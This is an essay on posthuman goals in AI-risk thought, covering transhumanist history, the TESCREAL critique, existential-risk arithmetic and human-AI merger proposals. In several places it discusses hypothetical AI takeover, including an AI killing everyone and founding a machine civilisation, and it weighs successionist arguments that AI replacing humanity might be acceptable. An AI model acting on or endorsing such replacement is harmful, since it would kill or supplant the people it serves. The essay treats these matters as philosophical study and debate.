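# Posthuman successors and human-machine merger as goals in AI-risk thought

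## What the goals are and how they arose alongside AI safety

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond the present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and experience. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, by alteration or by design, and far exceeds present human capacities. AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, including killing everyone. Transhumanism and AI safety developed together despite their seemingly opposite attitudes to change, and several of the people most afraid of AI also want humanity to become posthuman.

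In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom both warns about AI and treats becoming posthuman as a goal. He lists ways in which intelligent life from Earth could end, including a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A few pages later, he describes a future in which people go on living but never manage to become posthuman, and he counts this as a disaster of the same class. That second entry makes sense if the aim of safety is to protect what humanity could become, rather than to keep the human species as it is.

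### Four goals

"Becoming something else" covers at least four projects, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Biological enhancement alters a living human body. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) named drugs that improve memory, genetic screening of embryos before implantation, genetic engineering and anti-ageing medicine among the techniques that already existed or would probably arrive within a few decades. If a pill gave a woman of eighty the memory she had at thirty, nobody would wonder whether she was still the same person.

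Merger means joining human brains to AI systems closely enough that the two work as one agent. It would need a very good brain-computer interface, a device that lets a computer read signals from the brain or write signals to it. A paralysed man who moves a cursor by thinking uses such an interface but has not merged with the computer. Merger would begin roughly when he forms a plan and neither he nor his doctors can tell which part came from his brain and which from an AI.

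Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, goes further by replacing the brain with software. In the procedure Bostrom's history describes, technicians would scan a particular brain in great detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it through powerful microscopes. They would use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, combine it with computational models of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. If this worked, a mind with the original person's memories and personality would exist as software, in a robot body or a virtual world. Bostrom notes that transhumanists disagree about whether that person would have survived.

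The fourth goal is a population of wholly artificial successors. A successor is a being or population that replaces humanity as the main shaper of the future. Engineers would build these successors from scratch rather than copy them from human brains. For example, AI systems might settle other star systems and run their own affairs there, while the last humans live quietly on Earth or have died out. These systems and the uploaded violinist are all digital minds, meaning minds that run on a computer, but only the violinist was once human.

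The goals differ in who is still around afterwards. Enhancement leaves the same people in place, and merger at least keeps their brains as working parts. An upload has the memories of the person it was made from. Nobody now alive becomes an artificial successor, even if the successors treat us well. A person can want one of these things and dread another. Wanting a memory pill doesn't commit anyone to successionism, the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity, which is a further claim with its own defenders.

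The goals can also conflict. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes an upload that uses each gain in intelligence to make itself more intelligent still, until it far surpasses everyone else. It might then prevent anyone else from uploading. The world would reflect the preferences of one egoist who used to be human, and Bostrom classes that as an existential disaster too.

### From the extropians to existential risk

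Bostrom's 2005 history is the fullest account of how the movement formed. Bostrom is one of the main figures in it and refers to himself in the third person throughout, so it needs to be read with some care. It is a useful guide to the dates and organisations.

The word "transhumanism" seems to go back to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in 1957 for the belief that the human species could transcend itself as a whole. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good made the argument that links the movement to AI. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human intellectual activity could also surpass us at designing machines, so it would build a better machine, which would build a better one, and so on. He called the result an intelligence explosion, and the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. Later writers often called the upheaval the singularity. Hopes of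 posthuman life and fears of extinction both draw on this argument, since a machine that could redesign itself could presumably also greatly help or harm us.

Eric Drexler set an early pattern of both hoping for a powerful technology and fearing it. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) argued that engineers would one day build things atom by atom. That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for the technology and promote its safe use. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* (Bostrom's history gives the date as 1989), on the consequences of advances in robotics and uploading. The title is his name for the intelligent machines he expected to be humanity's offspring. This popular book thus discussed both uploading and artificial successors before there was much of a movement to argue over the difference.

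Transhumanism became a movement with the extropians. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. His principles included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that he later replaced with "open society". The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, told Tribune in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) that Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* was on the official reading list. The institute's most important activity was probably its mailing list, where many people first met transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. The economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg were among the regulars in the circle around it.

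Bostrom wanted a more respectable organization, and in early 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to get away from what critics had seen as the cultishness of earlier gatherings. Bostrom (1998) stated transhumanism's central idea in *What Is Transhumanism?*, writing that nearly all political thinking and futurology assumes the human condition is basically constant and that transhumanists reject this assumption. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

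Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to speed up AI before he worked on its safety. In 2000, aged twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about a self-improving AI sooner. By his later account, he supposed then that a mind so much more intelligent than ours would also see what was right and do it. Within a few years he had dropped that supposition and turned the institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) towards the dangers of AI.

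Bostrom's 2005 history describes Yudkowsky's views shortly after he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do if left to itself. Yudkowsky was then arguing that simple rules of conduct for an AI, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, would have deadly consequences that nobody intended. He proposed designing an AI that would work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect, and would take its goals from that. The problem he was working on is now called alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers, or humanity, would want it to pursue. His new view of superintelligence did not require him to give up hope of a posthuman future, and the history suggests he had not, since it still names him among the transhumanists whose central concerns included existential risk.

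The term "existential risk" was in use by then. Bostrom presented an early version of his paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he later offered the expanded text to Foresight's circle for comment. In the published acknowledgements, he thanks Robin Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of Yudkowsky's institute.

Bostrom called a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the disasters into four kinds:

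- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
- In a crunch, human life continues but permanently loses its chance of developing into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives in a form that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves until the things we value have all but disappeared.

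He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability below 25 per cent. He roughly ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He considered crunches much less likely than bangs.

Torres has summarised this original definition as covering anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilisation, which is half right. The posthuman future is built into the scheme, and the paper's abstract presents the subject as understanding the transition from a human to a posthuman society. But in two of the four categories posthumans do arrive and the outcome is still a catastrophe, because Bostrom in 2002 also required the future to hold much of what we value. In a note, he defined posthumanity as a society of enhanced beings that "we might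 one day be able to become". That wording easily covers uploads and enhanced humans but is a poor fit for machines built from scratch. Some later definitions of humanity in this literature are broader.

In the paper, Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he put superintelligence among those to speed up. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with the other risks, especially nanotechnology. He allowed a possible exception if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading. So at the start of the decade, the two men who did most to establish AI risk as a subject both favoured getting superintelligence sooner. Fear of AI began within the transhumanist programme, among people who wanted the technology and came to think that it might go wrong.

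### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have built a general thesis on histories like this one. Their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, and it groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism and extropianism, as described above;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
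- cosmism, a near relative of extropianism;
- rationalism, the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning and decisions;
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to look for the ways of doing the most good;
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the overriding one.

Gebru and Torres hold that these form one bundle. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page on which Gebru's research institute presents the paper, traces the bundle to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that eugenics supplied the ethical framework behind much of the drive for artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually an AI that can match people across most intellectual work), and that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among the people trying to build AGI. Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism.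 Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, quotes Torres's description of the future these ideologies share as an aim, in which humanity re-engineers itself, becomes immortal, colonises the universe and fills it with trillions of people. In this vision, superintelligent AGI is the most direct route to that future. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls the people who want to race ahead with AI "boosters" and those who expect it to kill us "doomers". On this account, the two groups share an origin and differ mostly over how dangerous the route is.

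The claim about descent is stronger than its opponents tend to admit. Julian Huxley, who gave the movement its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's history introduces him as the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund but leaves out the Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper, the founding document of the field, also includes a eugenicist's worry. It lists "dysgenic" pressures among the possible causes of a crunch, out of concern that people of high intellectual achievement have fewer children in some places. Bostrom then sets the worry aside because human evolution is far too slow for it to matter before genetic engineering or something else overtakes it.

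The same history recounts that American states forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and it condemns that record along with the Nazi one. But a programme of individual choice in enhancement lacks the coercion that made forced sterilisation a crime. When Sirius asked Torres about altering embryos to prevent horrific diseases, Torres said that it could be permissible in some circumstances, and worried mainly about who decides what counts as an improvement once the aim moves beyond disease. That seems to me the question that the history of eugenics leaves open, and one can put it to any transhumanist without first proving that transhumanism descends from eugenics.

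Ozy Brennan disputes the claim about a common aim in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan contrasts two people whom Gebru and Torres place in the bundle, Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody now knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause in AI research. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that those who delay it are responsible for deaths. A label that covers both men is a poor guide to what either wants done. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about advanced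 AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

Brennan is right about the policies but concedes a good deal about the aims. Brennan lists, among the assumptions Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, that intelligences descended from humanity "can and should spread across the stars". The "should" expresses a large goal. It leaves open whether those descendants are enhanced humans, uploads or machines, and what may happen to the rest of us on the way, so two people could agree with it fully and want very different futures.

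When Sirius, who once edited a transhumanist magazine, said that many of the people he had met there were ordinary liberals, Torres agreed but explained that the term was meant to capture the techno-utopian vision and point to its worst aspects, which had become the most influential. Globaia's digest of the *First Monday* paper also notes that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views described. Transhumanists agreed that people should be free to change themselves, but they have long disagreed about what is owed to those who stay as they are. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* distinguishes libertarian extropians, the liberal democrats of Bostrom's association, radical democrats and even a "neo-Nazi transhumanism", and complains that the libertarians had little interest in solidarity between posthumans and "normals".

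Shared intellectual origins can explain why AI-risk writers reach for the same scenarios, and why their founding definition of catastrophe refers to a posthuman future. They are also a good reason to look for such a goal in a writer who does not mention one, but they cannot show that the writer holds it, because people change their views. Yudkowsky founded an institute to hurry AI and within a few years reversed his view on whether to do so, and More rewrote his own principles. Torres is the clearest case, having criticized transhumanism in the mid-2000s and then become a transhumanist, reasoning that the technologies were inevitable and it was best to help steer them. Torres is now the movement's best-known opponent, so inferring Torres's present aims from that transhumanist period would get them backwards.

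We therefore have to examine each thinker separately, using dated texts. For each one, we need to determine which of the four goals they hold, if any, whether the goal helps or hinders the effort to make AI safe, and whether any part of the argument for it assumes that people now alive will die.

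## How existential-risk theory counts posthumans and present lives

The philosophers who developed the theory of existential risk have mostly used "human" in a broad sense, in which machines could replace us without humanity going extinct. Most people, by contrast, take human extinction from AI to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*. Many of these philosophers also accept calculations in which the people now alive are a tiny share of what extinction would destroy. Critics tend to treat the broad definition and the calculations as a single position, though a person can accept either without the other.

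### Who counts as human

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk already concerned intelligent life from Earth and did not mention the human species. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) likewise defined "humanity" as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and sorted existential catastrophes by what happens to it. Humanity may die out before it reaches technological maturity, by which Bostrom meant a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. It may survive but never reach maturity. It may also reach maturity but fail to realize most of the value then possible, either from the outset or after a good start.

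Bostrom left *Homo sapiens* out of the definition because he saw no reason to suppose that the boundary of a species follows anything we value. Biologists draw that boundary partly by which animals can breed with each other. If our descendants altered themselves until they could no longer have children with people like us, that would not necessarily be bad, and it might be very desirable. He also held that permanently preventing all such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe. This is a good argument about descendants who start out as us and change, but the definition covers much more, since an intelligent machine that engineers build from scratch also comes from Earth.

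In a footnote to *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants "with at least comparable moral status", including those of a different species and those with no biology. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. An intelligent machine with no feelings would pass Bostrom's test but probably fail theirs. Bostrom counts our replacement by unconscious machines as a flawed realisation of humanity's potential, which is an existential catastrophe but not an extinction.

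Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, names three outcomes that these definitions don't clearly separate. "Terminal extinction" means that *Homo sapiens* dies out for good. "Final extinction" means that it does so without leaving successors. "Normative extinction" means that there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Suppose an AI kills everyone on Earth next year. The AI is conscious and matters morally as much as any person. It copies itself, and the copies build a large and contented civilisation.

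If AI replaces all humans, humanity has survived on Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth continues. He would have to call the replacement an existential catastrophe only if the machines realised too little of the possible value. Greaves and MacAskill's definition gives the same result, provided that the AI is our "descendant", but they don't say whether building something is enough to make it a descendant or whether it must inherit anything else from us. In Torres's terms, this is terminal extinction but not final extinction. Nor is it normative extinction, unless a successor must have more than moral status. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a plainer definition of human extinction, the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, which this case meets whatever the machines are like.

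A broad definition of humanity doesn't make the killing acceptable. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) grants that someone who holds such a definition could still call it a horrible catastrophe. On that definition, it would be more like genocide than "omnicide", the murder of everyone, because some of humanity would be left.

Because of this ambiguity, Torres argues, two people who both say that we should avoid human extinction may agree only superficially. One may want *Homo sapiens* to continue, while the other uses Greaves and MacAskill's definition and is working to create a posthuman species that will supplant *Homo sapiens*, which the first would find repugnant. In 2023 Torres applied this point to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, whose signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and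 Geoffrey Hinton. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notices the same problem in *‘Humanity’*, finding that philosophers who write about extinction use "humanity" in many different ways, with no clear agreement on what it means.

The ambiguity is real, but Torres also makes the stronger claim that people inside the TESCREAL bundle do not ultimately care whether *Homo sapiens* survives. The definitions can't establish that. Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe, as he defines it, need not be bad all things considered, and something can also be terrible without being one. A writer who leaves the species out of a technical definition may still care about it. Torres has shown only that signing such a statement doesn't prove the signatory wants the species to survive.

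### Dying out and being gone

People who agree about who has died out can still disagree about why it is bad. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which the last people die, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards in which nobody exists. Nearly everyone thinks Going Extinct would be bad to the extent that people suffer or die early. Torres calls theories on which nothing else about extinction is bad "equivalence views". On these views, extinction would not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children and the last generation lived out its life in comfort.

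On "further-loss views", Being Extinct is also bad, because of everything that will never happen. Torres thinks Henry Sidgwick was probably the first to spell out what this implies. In 1874 he held that one person's celibacy is not obviously wrong, but that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists, by contrast, think it would be better for humanity not to exist than to continue existing, though most of them rule out killing as a way to bring this about. Torres suggests that if "human" means *Homo sapiens*, some versions of transhumanism and longtermism count as pro-extinctionist.

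Writers usually introduce further-loss views with a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The survivors of the first war could still have nearly all of history ahead of them. Torres draws the disagreement as a graph of badness against deaths. Both lines rise together until the last person dies. Then the equivalence theorist's line goes flat, while the further-loss theorist's rises sharply, for Parfit perhaps by an enormous amount.

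In 2013, the philosopher Peter Singer, with Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, stated the further-loss view bluntly. In a passage that Torres quotes, they say that billions of people would likely die painful deaths in an extinction, and that this would be very bad but by far not the worst thing about it: "The worst thing about human extinction is that there would be no future generations." Torres notes that Singer seems to have moved away from longtermism since.

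The meaning of the sentence depends on who can belong to a future generation. If machines with moral status can, then an AI that kills everyone and founds a contented civilisation avoids the loss these three writers thought worst, that of future generations, and causes only the one they ranked lower, the deaths of people now alive. Some further-loss theorists would still see a further loss in this outcome. Samuel Scheffler has argued that part of what shocks us about extinction is the loss of particular human activities we value, such as singing, jokes and family celebrations, and happy machines might have no interest in these. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes an ongoing dispute over whether our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives or also from a value that humanity has in its own right. Someone who counts only welfare has no reason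 in principle to prefer a trillion happy humans to a trillion equally happy machines.

Torres is "with some qualifications" an equivalence theorist, who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the people it would kill. Someone can hold an equivalence view without thinking extinction a small matter. Torres points out that people who knew everyone was about to die would suffer in a way that ordinary disasters don't cause, since nobody could tell them that it wasn't the end of the world. The qualifications matter, because the article says that for equivalence theorists like Torres extinction differs from other catastrophes only in degree. Torres's *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), which appeared a month later, includes among its key concepts the idea that extinction differs in kind.

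### Delay and risk in "Astronomical Waste"

To compare policies, a further-loss theorist needs some idea of how large the loss is. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the fact that stars are already burning and nobody is using their light. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds. Across the supercluster, that makes 10³⁸ lives a century, or about 10²⁹ lives for every second we delay settling it. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom also calculated the loss assuming 10 billion biological humans around each star, and it is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

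This looks like an argument for building everything as fast as possible. Bostrom thought the true lesson was a different one, and the reason takes three lines of algebra. Suppose that a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate until some fixed end date, T years from now, for a total of V. If we start d years late we lose the first d years, which is a share d/T of the total. If we instead lower the probability that it never happens by p, we gain pV on average. The gain equals the loss when

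p = d/T.

If the future lasts a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million" in 2003 because galaxies last for billions of years. A century's pause would give up one ten-millionth of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than that. He concluded that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk. In 2002 he had recommended hastening superintelligence as a protection against other dangers. That kind of reason can still count under the 2003 argument because it concerns safety, but wanting the benefits sooner carries almost no weight.

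V has dropped out of the formula, so the exchange rate between risk and delay is the same whether the future holds 10²³ biological people at a time or 10³⁸ digital ones. Someone who expected our descendants to stay on Earth for a billion years in their present bodies would also get the same rate. The rate depends on T, the length of the future. If T is only 10,000 years, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of a century, and people could then reasonably argue about the case for patience.

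### Eight billion lives against the future

The number of future people matters when we compare them with people alive now. Let N be the number who will live later if nothing cuts the future short. Lowering the probability of extinction by p then saves pN future lives on average. It also saves a share p of the people now alive, but that is too few to affect the result. Suppose every life counts equally, and a life that never begins is as great a loss as a life cut short. Then lowering the risk by p = 8 × 10⁹ / N is worth as much as saving the eight billion people alive now with certainty.

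Torres thinks the first estimate of N, the number of future people, probably came from the astronomer Carl Sagan in 1983. Sagan assumed that our species would last another 10 million years, with a steady population and hundred-year lives, and got 500 trillion people. Dividing the eight billion people alive today by 500 trillion gives 1.6 in 100,000. Longtermists who expect digital people throughout the reachable universe put N at 10⁵⁸ or more, which makes the ratio 8 × 10⁻⁴⁹ or less.

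| The future people | How many | Cut in extinction risk that equals eight billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth for a million years (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 8 in 100,000 |
| Humans on Earth for 10 million years (Sagan) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 in 100,000 |
| A billion humans on Earth for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 8 in 10 million |
| Biological humans across the Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁶ | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
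| Digital people across the Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10⁴⁵ | 8 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Digital people across the reachable universe (Torres, reporting longtermists) | 10⁵⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |

The first three rows include no posthumans or spaceships. Sagan's ordinary people on Earth already outnumber us by 62,500 to one, and adding posthumans only widens the gap. A critic who dismisses every digital mind as science fiction therefore still faces the conclusion, which depends on the assumption that lives that may never begin count as much as lives under way.

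Bostrom gave the estimate at the bottom of the table, 10⁵² emulated lives, a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He calculated that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger, but the conclusion is the same with either number.

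Posthumans and space settlement matter more when the question is how to spend a limited sum. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many lives $100 would save if spent on reducing various extinction risks, and compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. If the future holds only the 10¹⁴ people of an Earthbound civilization, $100 saves an expected 0.00003 lives through further asteroid detection and 0.02 through pandemic preparedness, so bednets save more. If the expected number of future people is 10¹⁸, those figures rise to 0.3 and 200, and both save more than bednets. Reaching 10¹⁸ doesn't require digital minds, because a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the solar system is enough.

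Even on the Earthbound estimate, AI safety work does better than bednets, at 100 lives for each $100. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for these figures. They also say that the neglect of AI safety is crucial to their argument. In 2021, when they were writing, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it.

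The wide definition of "human" creates a complication that the table doesn't show. The loss from a catastrophe is N lives only if the future is left empty or worthless, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI which seizes power might well populate space with minds that matter morally. If those minds flourish, as in the case of the contented machines, little of the future's welfare is lost. The loss is mainly the deaths of the eight billion people alive today, which is 8 parts in 10⁴⁹ of a future of 10⁵⁸ lives. Murdering everyone alive would therefore barely change the total, although whether that would make it permissible is a further moral question.

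### Objections and replies

All these sums take an impersonal view, which counts the value of lives whose existence depends on our choices. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, so extinction does not deprive the people it prevents from being born. Southan's *Summary*, a digest of a paper on duties to the far future, calls it controversial whether adding worthwhile lives to the population is good in itself. Even if it isn't, Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he put in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease.

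Greaves and MacAskill's figures support him. On their estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves 80,000 present lives on average, while spending the same money on bednets would save 250,000. The estimate assumes a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, which they regard as highly conservative. If the risk is 1 per cent, the AI spending saves 800,000 present lives, more than bednets would. People who care only about those now living can therefore have excellent reasons to spend on AI safety, but they can't argue that it is far more valuable than everything else.

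Person-affecting utilitarians may also no longer favor patience. Bostrom noted that if some people now alive have even a 1 per cent chance of surviving, through life extension, into an age of astronomical plenty, then a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age while waiting. He put this trade-off into an explicit model in 2026.

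Greaves and MacAskill have a different reply to person-affecting ethics. They accept that it may undercut the case for preventing extinction, but say the objection does not apply to the danger from superintelligence, because a large population will exist whether superintelligence goes well or badly, and we can affect how good those lives are. The two populations would contain different individuals, so the reply needs a "wide" person-affecting view, which pairs members of one population with members of the other and compares how each pair fares. Narrow versions do not allow comparisons between populations made up of different people, and Greaves and MacAskill find them implausible for that reason. In one of their scenarios a dictator uses superintelligence to rule for ever, and many of the people affected could be ordinary humans. But after an AI takeover, the population may consist almost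 entirely of machines, and if those machines feel nothing, there is nobody to compare with the people in the good outcome. This defence of the original arithmetic therefore sometimes depends on there being posthumans who can feel, though the arithmetic itself did not require posthumans.

Another objection accepts that most value lies in the far future but denies that we must therefore serve it. Ordinary morality includes constraints, which forbid some ways of producing good results, and prerogatives, which let us give our own lives and projects extra weight. Greaves and MacAskill answer that one ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor, and no serious constraint forbids it. They compare this to wartime, when people accept that they may have to give up luxuries and even live apart from their families. The argument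 suits their cases, a donor picking a charity or a graduate picking a career. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects a more sweeping claim that he calls the Stakes Principle, according to which constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high, so we ought to do whatever is best.

Mogensen also appeals to the non-identity problem. What we do now affects who will later meet and have children, so a policy that improves the distant future mostly brings different people into existence. It makes almost nobody better off than they would otherwise have been, and Mogensen thinks this gives plausible grounds for denying that we have the duty. Greaves and MacAskill raise a serious problem for this objection when they reply that the same reasoning would excuse us from fighting climate change, since most of the damage will fall on people whose identities depend on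 the policy we choose.

They are less convincing against the view that tiny benefits to each of very many individuals should not decide what we ought to do. Their counterexamples include a Briton in the Second World War deciding whether to fight, a choice that barely alters any other individual's prospects. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, whereas choosing to help the far future instead of the near future may. Floris (2026) offers a middle position, in which distant future people already have rights, but less stringent ones than ours. He thinks this rules out strong longtermism but leaves room for a moderate kind.

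Bostrom's 2013 paper proposes a rule called maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", where an outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. He calls it at best a rule of thumb, because there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe.

People can distrust tiny probabilities whatever they think about unborn people. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. A theory that forbids this is called "fanatical", and Greaves and MacAskill count the charge of fanaticism among the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

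Their main reply is that the alternatives are also hard to defend. They cite Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a series of gambles that starts with a modest, guaranteed benefit. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of success than the one before, but a vastly larger prize. Anyone with consistent preferences who refuses the last gamble must, at some step, turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a minute drop in probability.

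Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the probabilities are so small. Nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which guards against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and they estimate the effect of $1 billion on AI risk at one in 100,000, ten times as large. At that rate, a $10,000 donation has a one-in-ten-billion chance of changing the outcome, and they admit that the case is less clear for individuals. The charge of fanaticism is strongest at the bottom of the table. Trading eight billion lives for a change in risk of 8 × 10⁻⁴⁹ would be fanatical if anything is, but governments act on probabilities like Sagan's 1.6 in 100,000 when they regulate drinking water.

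Sagan's figure depends on humanity surviving for 10 million years. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised such estimates for overlooking the risks in later centuries. Suppose that every century, including this one, carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that 10 billion people live in each. If we survive this century, we can expect on average only nine more, with 90 billion people in them. To be worth eight billion lives, a cut in this century's risk would then have to be about 9 percentage points, nearly the whole risk, instead of 1.6 in 100,000. Future people still outnumber present ones in this model, but by about eleven to one instead of 62,500 to one. So the more dangerous someone thinks the coming centuries are, the less value they can claim for surviving this one.

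The population figures are also open to doubt. Greaves and MacAskill mention in a footnote that richer societies have fewer children, and that some people therefore expect the human population to fall indefinitely after 2100. They also have "some sympathy" with the complaint that their probabilities are arbitrary. They show that their result for AI would be overturned if the future held 10¹⁴ people, the risk of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk. Spending $100 would then save 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same money would save if spent on bednets. They find that combination of assumptions unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree.

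For Sagan's 10 million years to be the expected length of the future, existential risk would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 per century. In 2013 Bostrom gave three reasons to expect a steep fall once a civilisation is technologically mature. Self-sustaining colonies in space would protect humanity from any disaster confined to one planet, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and the civilisation would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers to help it foresee dangers. These are features of the posthuman future, which the first three rows of the table leave out. Anyone who wants to count Sagan's 500 trillion people without assuming that future needs another reason to think that the risks we create will almost disappear.

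## Human enhancement and brain-computer merger as safety measures

Most existential-risk theorists see a posthuman future as part of what safety protects, so they think changing humans can wait until AI is under control. Others argue that changing humans first would make AI safer. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have argued for merging humans with AI, on the grounds that AI can't leave behind people who think together with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt AI development while biologists find ways to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve alignment.

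### The case for merger

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces, and has argued for them mostly on the basis of speed. At a summit in Dubai in February 2017, he said that a computer can send a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. He suggested that a fast enough link between brain and computer would bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence, and might solve the problem of controlling AI. At Neuralink's public launch in July 2019, he added that even a benign AI would leave humans behind unless they had the option of merging with it.

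Altman proposed the same remedy because he worried about conflict. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he expected superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He argued that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will fight. Humans could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed, or they could work out how to merge. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

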